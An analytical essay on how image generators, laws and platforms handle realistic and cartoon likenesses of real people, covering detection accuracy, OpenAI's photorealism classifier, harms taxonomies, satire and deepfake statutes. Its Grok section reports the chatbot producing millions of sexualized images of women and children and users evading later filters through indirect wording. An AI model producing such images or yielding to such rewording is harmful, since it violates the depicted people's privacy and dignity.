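All these figures date quickly. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Das reports that US adults identify about 71 percent of images from early Midjourney models, but only 54 percent of images from models released since 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* compares pictures from four generators released between 2022 and 2025, all given the same request for a person explaining cell division in a university meeting room. The pictures become steadily more realistic. Under a belief threshold, the same request can therefore move from permitted to forbidden without any change to the rule.

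OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026), which describes the model's risks and safety tests, warns that the model's "heightened realism" could, without safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes than the company's earlier models did. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, also from 2026, repeats the warning almost word for word, comparing the new model with 2.0. Neither card reports how often viewers mistake the pictures for photographs, so the warnings don't show how large the change is. They do imply that a company can't assume the results of testing viewers on one model will hold for the next.

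Viewers also adapt, but not always usefully. In Kim and Kim's study, people who said they encountered AI content more often were somewhat more accurate. But *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) describes research in which people trusted outdated visual cues and overestimated their skill. According to the Australian National University's account of the same study (2026), the generated faces fooled even the "super-recognizers," people with exceptional ability to recognize faces, who made up 36 of the 125 participants.

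Training helps to some extent. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), participants caught 42 percent of generated images before seeing a few examples and 56 percent afterward. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports that a 30-minute lesson with 50 generated and seven real images improved the judgment of US government analysts, but the researchers ran that experiment in 2024. A more recent training study, which the university describes in *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), also had good results, but it used faces from StyleGAN3, an older kind of generator. Its lead researcher said that teaching people to look for flaws such as a sixth finger has had limited success, partly because the flaws are disappearing.

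Skepticism can also lead viewers to reject real photographs. In Kramer and colleagues' second experiment, participants rejected about 30 percent of the genuine celebrity photographs. If viewers learned to doubt every photograph, a belief threshold read literally would stop covering even perfect fakes, because a reasonable viewer would no longer take them as authentic. Rule makers can avoid this by asking whether viewers *could* take a picture as authentic, as the earlier definition of a deepfake does.

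Software that detects generated pictures has a similar problem with new models. *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box* tested 16 detection methods on images from 291 generators. The best detector averaged 75 percent accuracy and the worst 37.5 percent. Average accuracy on images from recent commercial generators, including Midjourney v7, was only 18 to 30 percent. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026), from the developers of the BitMind detection system, cites evidence that detectors trained on material from before 2023 perform measurably worse on fakes from 2024 and 2025. BitMind's developers have an interest in this conclusion because their system relies on constant retraining, but other results also suggest it.

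*Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) is the most recent of these tests, and its results are less bleak. It retrained several detectors on the same data and compared their AUC on 33 generators with their AUC on the 14 newest. One detector fell from 0.915 to 0.856, and the best, which the researchers developed themselves, fell from 0.961 to 0.934. The weakest did not decline. Good training data can evidently reduce how much a detector's performance drops on newer generators.

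Detectors can also miss AI-generated drawings. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) describes detectors that look reliable on familiar generators but miss a substantial share of artwork from a newer one. A newsroom that relied on such a tool to check a courtroom sketch could mistake a fake for a human artist's work.

A company that runs an image generator already knows that its output is generated, so it needs a classifier that detects whether the output looks like a photograph. That may be a more stable test than whether a picture is generated, because genuine photographs change slowly. The classifier can still become outdated through its training examples. If engineers trained it on generated faces that seemed realistic in 2022, it may keep flagging glossy portraits that no longer convince anyone.

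### A classifier for photographic appearance

OpenAI built a classifier of this kind for the March 2025 launch of image generation in ChatGPT and described it in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). To protect children, OpenAI did not allow users to edit uploaded photorealistic pictures of them at launch, so it needed a way to find such pictures. It started from a classifier it had used to identify minors in Sora, its video generator.

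The classifier gives every uploaded image one of three labels: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult, or photorealistic child. If a picture shows both an adult and a child, the label should be "child." OpenAI tested the classifier on nearly 4,000 images of adults and children, some photorealistic and some not.

| Category | Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealistic person, adult or child | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 |
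| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

*Recall* is the share of the images in a category that the classifier finds. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are correct. OpenAI did not publish the underlying counts, but simple arithmetic gives approximate ones for the first row:

$$\text{found}\approx 0.99\times 2033\approx 2013,\qquad \text{missed}\approx 20$$

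$$\text{all flags}\approx \frac{2013}{0.905}\approx 2224,\qquad \text{wrong flags}\approx 2224-2013=211$$

If the set held about 4,000 images, about 1,967 of them were not photorealistic, and the classifier flagged roughly 211 of those, or one in nine, as photographic. OpenAI did not say which pictures these were, but polished 3D renders and very realistic paintings seem likely.

The age labels are also cautious. A recall of 0.776 means about 206 of the 919 photorealistic adults did not get the label "adult." Only about 20 photorealistic people of any age got the label "no photorealistic person," so the classifier must have labeled at least about 186 of the adults, or a fifth, as children. OpenAI says it tuned the classifier to choose "child" in doubtful cases. That makes sense when the alternative is letting someone alter a photograph of a real child, but it means many young-looking adults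 could not edit their own pictures.

Precision also depends on what people upload. About half of the test images were photorealistic, but on a site for illustrators the share might be only 100 of every 1,000. At the same error rates, the classifier would correctly flag 99 of those 100 but would also flag about 97 of the other 900, so nearly half of its flags would be wrong. If 900 of every 1,000 uploads were photographs, only about one flag in 80 would be wrong. A company running such a classifier on generated pictures, where cartoons may be common, could not assume the published precision of 0.905.

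The test nevertheless suggests that a company can enforce a threshold for how photographic a picture looks with few misses if it accepts a fair number of false alarms. The test doesn't measure whether viewers would believe what a picture shows. The classifier judges only appearance, so it should give the same label to a passport photo and a photorealistic picture of a senator on a dinosaur.

### Judging a picture by its effect on viewers

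People worry about fake photographs because viewers believe them. Film grain and lens blur matter only because they make belief more likely, so there is a good argument for basing the threshold on how likely viewers are to believe a picture. Such a threshold could leave alone the 1980s-style portraits, whose viewers mostly know about the trend, and still cover the fake courtroom sketch. It also wouldn't need rewriting as new models come out. OpenAI has moved some way toward judging effects. In both of its 2026 system cards, it describes a shift from matching images against a list of categories to evaluating the risk of harmful outcomes.

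A company has to decide before anybody has seen the picture, without knowing what caption the user will write, who will see the post or whether they will see it on a phone. Kim and Kim found that people on computers were 3.65 percentage points more accurate than people on phones. On phones, accuracy fell by about 0.6 points with each year of age. If that decline were steady, a 65-year-old would score about 24 points lower than a 25-year-old. It is unclear which of them is the "reasonable viewer."

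Pictures from the same model also differ in how convincing they are. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) used a separate study to select Stable Diffusion portraits that people consistently recognized as synthetic. A company cannot run such a study for every picture it produces. A picture can also become more convincing after it leaves the generator, for instance when somebody copies a still from a satirical video without its AI notice.

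These difficulties lead companies back to judging a picture by its appearance, which they can check when the picture is generated. They can refine that check by considering the request, for instance by allowing plainly impossible scenes and looking more closely at styles that people treat as records, such as courtroom sketches. When a photographic version is too risky, some systems offer a drawing of the same person instead.

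Supporters of a more permissive approach reply that if a company can't predict what viewers will believe, it can tell them where the picture came from. OpenAI attaches two kinds of *provenance* information (information about a file's origin) to pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.5. One follows C2PA, an industry standard for cryptographically signed records of how a file was created and edited. The other is SynthID, Google DeepMind's invisible watermark, which is embedded in the picture itself and detectable with compatible software. Platforms can use either to display a label next to a picture.

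OpenAI concedes that there is "no single solution to provenance." The C2PA record is easy to lose. Wu and colleagues point out that it can disappear when a platform re-encodes a picture or when somebody converts the file or takes a screenshot. A watermark does not depend on that record, but it is invisible, so somebody has to run the right detector and tell viewers the result. Neither helps much with open models such as Qwen-Image 2.1, which people can run on their own computers outside a company's moderation. Viewers may even come to trust unlabeled pictures more, although a missing label does not prove that a picture is real.

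Even a label that survives describes only the file. Wu and colleagues stress that a valid credential can show how somebody made a picture without showing that the event in it took place. A perfect record of origin would have confirmed that the 2017 photograph of Trump was genuine, but it would not have supported the claim that he was asleep. For decisions with serious consequences, Wu and colleagues recommend authenticated source records and independent confirmation through another channel. Payne did something similar when he checked the fireworks picture against agency photographs.

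## Harms that a change of style does not remove

A check like Payne's helps people who might otherwise believe a fake photograph. It does little for a woman whose photo a stranger has edited to show her in a bikini, if everyone who sees the picture knows that a chatbot made it. Whether a cartoon would have spared her depends on how much of the harm comes from viewers believing the picture is real and how much comes from how it depicts her.

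### Which harms depend on realism

Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, drew on earlier writing about deepfakes and online abuse to sort the harms into seven groups, including representational and illocutionary harms. Representational harms occur when a model gets a person's culture or features wrong, for instance by showing the Japanese emperor at a lunch that has little to do with Japan. Illocutionary harms, a term from the philosophy of language, occur when people have to say something they would rather not, such as publicly denying that they did what a fake shows.

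We can check each group for harms that a recognizable drawing could still cause, although Bariach and colleagues did not sort the groups by realism.

| Group of harms | What realism adds | What a recognizable drawing can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Reputational | Apparent proof that the person did something | Ridicule the person or repeat an accusation |
| Sexual | Apparent proof that the person posed | Use the person for someone's gratification, or to humiliate them |
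| Child sexual abuse imagery | The look of a record of abuse | Sexualize an identifiable child |
| Security | Credible blackmail and fake endorsements | Harass or bully |
| Representational | Little | Distort the person's features or culture, possibly more than a photograph would |
| Misinformation | Most of the harm | Illustrate a false story, as a fake courtroom sketch could |
| Illocutionary | Pressure to deny the event | Force the person to ask platforms to remove the picture |

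Misinformation depends most on realism. Blackmail does too, because a threat to publish a cartoon is weak. A drawing removes some of the harm in the other groups, though how much varies.

Bariach and colleagues also separate harms that arise from making a picture from harms that arise only from distributing it. They place most harms in the second category, because the user who makes a picture knows it is artificial. Sexual pictures are an exception. Legal scholars they cite argue that these pictures violate a person's privacy, even though the body is not the person's own, because they turn that person's identity into a fictitious sexual one. That argument applies to drawings as well, since it doesn't require anybody to be fooled.

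In other respects the taxonomy fits drawings badly. Under its definition, a picture is a likeness only if it identifies somebody and tends to leave viewers unsure whether it really shows them. The definition comes from lawsuits over look-alikes and over a tattooed back on a Cardi B album cover, in which the parties disagreed about who was shown. A competent caricature of Trump creates no such uncertainty, so on a literal reading it isn't a likeness. Yet Bariach and colleagues begin their legal history with drawings, the unauthorized illustrations of a famous actress on her deathbed that a French court ordered seized in 1858.

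The taxonomy also has no natural place for a picture that deliberately shows someone as vermin, because its group of representational harms concerns a model's accidental biases. For harms that depend on context, it recommends watermarks that reveal a picture as synthetic, but these add nothing to a cartoon. Bariach and colleagues note that harm also depends on what a picture implies about its subject, which is more useful for judging drawings.

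### The Grok episode

The most detailed account of how Grok came to undress people in images is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a finding under the country's private-sector privacy law. People could use Grok, xAI's chatbot, inside the social network X, through its own app and website, or by addressing the @Grok account, which replied in public threads. In July 2025, xAI gave Grok a new image model better at preserving the face in an uploaded photo. On December 23 and 24, X added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on the site, including pictures other people had posted.

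The companies told the commissioner that they began investigating on December 28, the day the @Grok account apologized for a sexualized picture of two girls who looked between 12 and 16. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that demand rose sharply on December 31, when Elon Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. The account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

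Many users asked Grok to remove the clothes from photos of women and children, put them in bikinis or place them in sexual poses. The women included actresses and influencers as well as ordinary users of X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* mentions a girl's before-school selfie that someone turned into a bikini picture. By January 7, according to Futurism, some users were having Grok put women in bikinis with swastikas on them.

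Three groups estimated the scale. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, published its figures in *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). Conger and her colleagues at *The New York Times* used two AI models to classify images and checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, also used an AI model.

| Analysis | Period | Images examined | What counted | Result |
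|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | Dec. 25 to Jan. 1 | About 20,000 | People in minimal attire | About half |
| Conger and colleagues | Jan. 1 to 7 | 525,000 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of the 4.4 million |
| CCDH | Dec. 29 to Jan. 8 | 20,000 | Sexualized photorealistic images of anyone | About 65%, or 3 million |

These totals are not counts of victims. CCDH treated swimwear as sexualized and did not look at the prompts, so its figure includes images of invented people and of people who had asked for pictures of themselves. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualized images of children is based on 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

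CCDH's definition was also limited to "photorealistic depictions," Engadget reported. The headline figure of 23,000 therefore left out about 9,900 cartoon-style images of children, mostly in anime style, that Red Hot Cyber reported. The 9,900 figure does not show how many of those cartoons depicted real children.

Deception probably played a small part in what happened on X. Users made requests in public threads and @Grok replied beneath them, so readers could see that the pictures were fake and often who had requested them. One woman wrote under a picture of herself, "I didn't give you my permission." She was objecting to what somebody had done with her likeness, and a clear AI label would not have resolved that objection.

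On January 8, xAI restricted image generation through @Grok to paying users. It told the Canadian commissioner that it had also blocked the account from making sexualized deepfakes of identifiable people that day, and had extended the block to its other services on January 14. According to Kapoor's *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (2026), X announced on January 14 that it had stopped the account's "editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis." X also blocked users from generating such pictures where they were illegal. The announcement made no exception for cartoons.

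AI Forensics found that the share of @Grok's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10 percent by January 13 and 14. That sample overlaps with the announcement, so earlier steps probably caused most of the drop, including the paywall, which reduced the number of people making pictures. The improvement did not extend to Grok's own website and app, which still produced full nudity and sexual acts. On January 19, AI Forensics was still finding sexualized pictures of people who appeared to be minors.

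Later tests found that the restrictions were uneven. Conger and colleagues reported that by January 22, @Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* found a gap between the treatment of women and men. Social Media Today reported that Reuters could still obtain deepfake nudes in early February. The filters seem to have detected certain garments, subjects and phrasings more reliably than the sexualization of a real person, so users could get around them with indirect wording.

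X told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada in March that violations had fallen by about half. The commissioner replied in June that it was unclear what total had been halved, and concluded that the companies had not shown their safeguards to be effective. That month WIRED reviewed hundreds of public Grok links and found dozens of highly sexualized pictures and videos of famous women, including congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) relays that some were photorealistic and others were animated or obviously synthetic. ChatGPT, Meta AI and Claude refused WIRED's test prompts, while Gemini refused one and fulfilled another. Researchers told WIRED that xAI's filters did appear to have reduced the digital undressing of real people.

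xAI has continued to place responsibility on users. In July it sued a man whom it accused of making child sexual abuse material, and Novak (2026), in *Elon Musk Trained Grok Users to Expect Sexual Deepfakes*, quotes its complaint as calling Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control." The same month the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order permanent safeguards, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*. She alleges that Grok produced sexualized images and an abusive video of her, and according to Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) she also wants the company to delete them. A European Union ban on nudification tools took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed new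 rules or better enforcement of the ones it had.

If xAI had barred only photorealistic pictures of real people, it would have stopped most of what CCDH counted. But a user who wanted to humiliate a particular woman could have asked for an anime picture of her instead. The animated pictures that WIRED found suggest that some users are content with animation.

### A cartoon of a weeping woman

On March 27, 2025, two days after OpenAI added its new image generator to ChatGPT, the White House posted a cartoon on X in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. It showed a stout immigration officer handcuffing a crying woman in front of an American flag. Axios' *Trump turns migrants into memes to promote deportation agenda* (2025) describes the picture as AI-generated and similar to the Ghibli-style portraits then spreading from ChatGPT, but this does not establish that the White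 House used ChatGPT.

News reports identify the woman as Virginia Basora-Gonzalez. The United States had deported her after a conviction for fentanyl trafficking, according to NDTV, and immigration officers later arrested her in Philadelphia on suspicion of illegal reentry. The Daily Beast quotes the White House as writing that she "wept when taken into custody (picture attached)." If so, the cartoon depicted a real event.

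A rule based only on realism would have allowed the White House's cartoon of the arrest, because no reasonable viewer would take it for a photograph. A presentation threshold comes closer to covering it, because the White House presented the cartoon as a picture of a real arrest, much as a newspaper presents a courtroom sketch. But that threshold is meant to catch false records, and by the government's account this one was broadly accurate. The objection to the post is that the government turned a prisoner's distress into entertainment, and she would have had the same complaint about an unaltered photograph.

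In January 2026 the White House used the same insult in a realistic picture. Officers had arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights attorney, four days after a protest at a church in St. Paul. Fortune (2026) reported that the Homeland Security secretary's account posted the original photograph, and that the White House then posted a version altered to show Levy Armstrong crying. She had not been crying, and her face also appeared to have been darkened, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A White House spokesman wrote "The memes will continue" in response to objections.

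Common Dreams calls pictures of sobbing targets "a house style of sorts" for the account. It also cites a case from July 2025, when the White House edited the official photo of Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman, to make him appear to be crying over an immigration raid he had criticized. A rule that applied only to photorealistic pictures would cover those of Gomez and Levy Armstrong but not the one of Basora-Gonzalez, who had the least power of the three to respond.

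### How people judge pictures made without consent

Surveys suggest that people object to more than deception. In *Violation of my body*, Brigham and colleagues (2024) asked 315 people in the United States about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves made without their consent. Respondents strongly opposed making such material and opposed sharing it even more, especially if it showed a sexual act. Some were more tolerant of seeking it out. Answers also varied with the respondent's gender and with who the imagined creator was.

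Umbach and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*. Respondents considered deepfake pornography harmful, though many knew little about it, and 2.2 percent said they had been victims.

An earlier study, *Deepfake Privacy* (Kugler and Pace, 2021), is closer to the question of style. Kugler and Pace asked a representative sample of US adults to judge deepfake videos, some of them labeled as fictional. The label made non-sexual videos seem substantially less wrong, but not pornographic ones. That is what one would expect if false belief accounts for most of the wrong in a non-sexual fake but not in a sexual one.

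None of these surveys compared a cartoon with a realistic picture of the same scene. Brigham and colleagues asked about deepfakes, which they define as hyper-realistic. A label on a video changes what viewers believe but not what they see, whereas a cartoon changes both. It is quite possible that people would mind a sexual cartoon of themselves less than a labeled video, because the cartoon shows nothing that looks like their body. A researcher could test this by describing the same scene to different groups as a photograph, a labeled photograph or a drawing, but no such experiment seems to have been published.

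### Sexual pictures, children and dehumanizing caricature

For sexual pictures of adults, existing evidence favors the same rule for every style. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada has similarly held that a generated image of an identifiable person is that person's information whether or not what it shows is real. A sexual drawing may do less damage than a fake photograph because it can't lead an employer to believe that the woman posed. But it still makes her a sexual object to people who know her, and the user could nearly always have asked for a picture of nobody in particular.

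Nudity is hardest to judge in political satire. In 2016 an artists' collective put up statues of a naked Donald Trump in several American cities, as a joke about the emperor without clothes. A ban on all nudity would rule out a cartoon that made the same joke. A narrower ban on sexual acts and on pictures meant to arouse would allow the cartoon, but a classifier that looks for bare skin would have trouble telling it from the banned pictures.

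There is no comparable exception for sexualized pictures of real children, in any style. A child cannot consent, and no political point requires such a picture. Bariach and colleagues note that people generally regard making these images as harmful in itself, even before anyone shares them.

Anime gives adults large eyes and small faces, which makes the age of a drawn figure hard to judge. When the user has uploaded a photo, the company can estimate the person's age from the photo rather than the drawing. If the photo shows a schoolgirl, the system should refuse to sexualize her, even if the drawing would look like a grown woman.

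Non-sexual pictures of children are harder to sort. A child might upload a classmate's photo and ask for a cartoon with a pig's snout to mock her, and a parent might request a similar cartoon for a birthday card. The company may be unable to tell the two requests apart.

*Dehumanizing caricature* portrays a person as less than human, often by drawing on an old slur against a group. A drawing can be worse than a photograph because such slurs work by exaggeration. If a caricature program like Brennan's computes its average face mostly from white faces, it will exaggerate the racial features of everyone else, even when nobody intends an insult.

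Cartoonists have long drawn politicians as animals or objects, and most of those drawings insult one person. Caricatures of Louis-Philippe as a pear, for example, mocked only him. But a drawing of a Black politician as an ape repeats a racist claim about all Black people. A system that checks only whether the target is a public figure would allow it. A ban on showing people as animals would block it, but would also block a cartoon of a finance minister as a fat cat.

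### When a harsh picture is satire

Caricature is supposed to insult. A cartoonist who draws a minister as a coward wants the public to think less of him, so a rule against humiliating pictures would prohibit much of the genre. Powerful people would gain the most from such a rule, because cartoonists draw them most often and they have the lawyers and officials to enforce it. Daumier, for example, was imprisoned for a caricature. Courts in the United States have accepted much of this reasoning. It also applies to image companies, because a company that wants to stay on good terms with a government has a motive to judge cartoons of that government's leader degrading.

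The White House's Ghibli-style cartoon mocked a woman in handcuffs, whereas the argument for allowing satire assumes that the weak are mocking the strong. One could therefore try to distinguish satire from humiliation by how powerful the target is, and allow harsh pictures of people who hold office or have comparable influence.

Power alone does not separate them. The insult also has to concern a matter of public relevance, such as the target's decisions, statements or fitness for office. CCDH's sample included a picture of Ebba Busch, Sweden's deputy prime minister, in a bikini with white fluid on her head. She is powerful, but the picture has nothing to do with how she has used her power. Somebody could have made the same picture of any woman, and users did so with thousands of others.

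Relevance to a public issue is not enough by itself either. Defenders of the White House could fairly say that the arrest was public business, because fentanyl trafficking is a serious crime and immigration enforcement was among the most disputed subjects in American politics. But the joke was about the arrested woman's crying, which has no bearing on her crime or on border policy.

The two tests give sensible answers in most of these cases. They would allow a cartoon of Gomez in tears, since he is a member of Congress and the tears mock a position he took in public. They would not allow the photorealistic version to pass as a photograph, which is a matter for the realism threshold. They would exclude the pictures of Busch and Basora-Gonzalez. Levy Armstrong's case is harder. She is a prominent activist, so a cartoon about the controversial protest she led seems fair, but she was in custody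 when the government posted its picture and could not reply.

The tests still miss dehumanizing caricature. In 2018 the Australian cartoonist Mark Knight drew Serena Williams stamping on her racket after her outburst in the US Open final. Williams was one of the most famous athletes in the world, and her conduct on court was a legitimate subject. Many critics thought her exaggerated face resembled the racist drawings of the Jim Crow era, but Australia's press council found that the cartoon did not breach its standards. People who agree about her fame and the relevance of the match can still disagree about whether the drawing mocks her temper or her race.

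An image generator also has less information than a press council. It can often identify the target, but it usually has no information about who is asking or what caption will go with the picture. A request for a stern officer handcuffing a weeping woman, drawn like a children's film, could come from a government that wants to mock her or just as well from an activist making a poster against deportation. Without the White House's caption, many people would probably take the Ghibli picture for an activist's poster.

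## What the law says about drawings and realistic replicas

Most deepfake laws apply only to pictures that look real, so they would not cover the White House's Ghibli-style cartoon of a weeping woman. Older laws on likeness usually cover drawings too, but many apply only when someone uses a face to sell something. An artist who draws a charcoal portrait can therefore comply with a deepfake law and still lose a lawsuit under an older likeness law.

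### Laws with a realism threshold

The US TAKE IT DOWN Act (2025) made it a crime to publish intimate pictures of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The EU's AI Act (2024) requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Senate, would give everyone a right to control digital copies of their face and voice, and the Danish government has proposed a similar right. All four depend on how real a picture looks, but they word the threshold differently.

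| Law | Words that set the threshold | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" | Criminal rules in force since May 2025, platforms' removal duty since May 2026 |
| EU AI Act | "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful" | Disclosure duty applies from August 2, 2026 |
| NO FAKES Act | "highly realistic electronic representation" (2025 version) | Bill, placed on the Senate calendar in June 2026 |
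| Danish likeness bill | "Realistic digitally generated imitations" (earlier draft, in translation) | Introduced on October 8, 2026, not yet in force |

The US crime covers what Congress calls a "digital forgery," an intimate picture of an identifiable person that a reasonable person, viewing it as a whole, would find indistinguishable from an authentic one. This is close to an appearance threshold, because it depends on how the picture compares with an authentic one, not on whether anybody believed the event took place. A realistic nude could still meet the definition even if everyone in the thread knew that a chatbot had made it. A defendant might argue, though, that a large "AI" stamp across the picture makes it distinguishable. Congress did not define "indistinguishable" here, but its definition of the word in the federal child pornography statute excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures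 and paintings. A court would probably read the newer Act the same way, in which case a sexual anime picture of a real woman would not be a digital forgery.

Most of the bikini pictures that Grok's users made would also not be crimes under the Act, however realistic they were. The Act takes its definition of an intimate depiction from a 2022 law, which covers exposed genitals and female nipples, sexual fluids and sexually explicit conduct. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors also have to prove that the person did not consent to publication, that the person had not voluntarily exposed in a public or commercial setting what the picture shows, and that publication caused harm or was intended to. They must also show that what the picture depicts is not "a matter of public concern," a requirement that may protect a political joke such as the naked statues of Trump. The maximum sentence is two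 years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor.

*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains that the Act's criminal provisions took effect at once, while platforms had a year to prepare for the removal rules. Within 48 hours of a valid request, platforms must now remove an "intimate visual depiction" that someone published without the consent of the person shown. Congress used that term in the removal clause instead of the narrower "digital forgery." Since the Act defines a digital forgery as one kind of intimate visual depiction, a lawyer could argue that a sexual cartoon of an identifiable woman is another kind, and that platforms have to remove it even though publishing it is not a crime.

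Courts could reject that reading. The National Association of Attorneys General describes a related dispute in *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*. Victims have been able to sue over authentic intimate pictures since 2022, but whether they can also sue over forgeries is unsettled. Because Congress created separate offenses for the two, courts may infer that it meant the 2022 right to sue to cover only authentic pictures. Platforms have little reason to wait for an answer, because the Act protects them when they remove too much in good faith. A cautious platform will probably take the cartoon down.

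Section 1466A of the federal criminal code bans obscene depictions of minors in sexually explicit conduct, "including a drawing, cartoon, sculpture, or painting." Prosecutors do not have to prove that the child exists. The TAKE IT DOWN Act leaves these obscene depictions to Section 1466A.

The EU's definition is broader in one way, because it concerns what people would believe. A deep fake must resemble existing persons, objects, places, entities or events and falsely appear "authentic or truthful." A generated courtroom sketch of a celebrity could arguably meet this test, since viewers might take it for an artist's record of a real hearing. The same sketch would not meet the American definition because it doesn't look like a photograph.

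The EU's disclosure duty applies to *deployers*, meaning people and organizations that use an AI system for more than personal, non-professional purposes, so someone who posts a fake for fun is exempt. If the picture belongs to an "evidently artistic, creative, satirical, fictional or analogous" work, the deployer must still disclose that it contains generated material, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. A satirical magazine might put the notice in a caption instead of across a minister's face. Companies that provide generators must also mark synthetic images in machine-readable form, whether or not the images look realistic. A cartoon of Trump asleep at the summit would need this mark but no public notice. The fake press photograph would need the mark too, and a magazine that ran it would have to disclose that it was generated.

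The NO FAKES Act would go beyond disclosure and intimate pictures. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes Passes* (2026), a statement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. *NO FAKES Act of 2026 (US S.4591)*, a page by the Free Speech Coalition, the adult industry's trade association, describes the bill's "digital replicas" as realistic recreations of a specific person in content where they did not appear, or where their real performance was materially altered. Digital replicas can include still images, according to Piracy Monitor's *US bi-partisan support for AI deepfakes bill*.

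The 2025 version of the NO FAKES Act covered only replicas that were both "highly realistic" and "readily identifiable" as the person, so it would have excluded ordinary caricatures and photorealistic pictures of invented people. It also exempted commentary, satire and parody, unless the replica showed sexually explicit conduct. LegiScan's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) records that the committee approved a substitute text in 2026, so these details may have changed. Republican senators Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised free-speech concerns as the committee approved it, according to Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right*.

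### Denmark's distinction between imitation and caricature

Denmark's proposal belongs with these newer laws, but it would protect everyone's appearance and voice. Culture Minister Zenia Stampe introduced the current bill in October 2026 and hopes it can take effect at the new year, B.T. reported in *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). The notes to an earlier version, the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, which was planned to start on July 1, explain in unusual detail what the culture ministry considers realistic.

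The ministry considers a picture realistic if people are likely to confuse it with an actual representation of the person. Discreet fangs or elf ears might not prevent confusion, but neon green skin and pink eyes probably would. The ban also doesn't cover pictures set in a recognizable fantasy world. Drawn and painted portraits are exempt too, even realistic ones, because the ministry assumes that nobody can confuse them with reality. That is doubtful for photorealist paintings, which can look like photographs when viewed on a phone.

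Clearly stating that a picture is a digital imitation would also generally exempt it from the ban, so the Danish test depends more than the American one on whether people believe the picture is real. The draft covers only pictures made available to the public, so people could still show a realistic imitation at a private party.

The ban has a separate exception for caricature, satire, parody and criticism of power, unless the imitation is misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests. The ministry gives the example of a realistic imitation of a police chief urging people to take the law into their own hands. The ban would apply even if whoever published it showed that they meant no harm. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the October bill keeps an exception of this kind.

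An obvious cartoon hardly needs the exception, because it isn't a realistic imitation. The exception matters for satire that looks real, which is also the satire most likely to mislead. The Danish think tank Justitia has warned that Danish law doesn't clearly define "misinformation", and a member of parliament raised this concern with the minister in *Spørgsmål 29*. Stampe concedes that the line will be hard to draw and wants the courts to draw it. She also told B.T. that someone had turned a picture from her profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She found it deeply intrusive, even if the video ended with the word "satire" or appeared on a satirical page.

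The draft provides for compensation and removal but no criminal punishment, though Danish criminal law already covers some of the same conduct. According to the ministry's notes, a person can commit an offense by improperly manipulating someone's appearance in material they share. If the material is sexual, producing it is enough. The ministry mentions no requirement that such material look real.

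### Laws that protect a likeness in any medium

Many US states recognize a *right of publicity*, a person's right to control the commercial use of their identity. The laws vary, but courts have long applied them to drawings. In 1978 *Playgirl* published a picture of a naked Black man seated in the corner of a boxing ring. A federal judge in New York described it as something between representational art and a cartoon. The caption called the man "Mystery Man," but the judge recognized Muhammad Ali's features and noted that an accompanying verse called the figure "the Greatest." He granted Ali a preliminary injunction.

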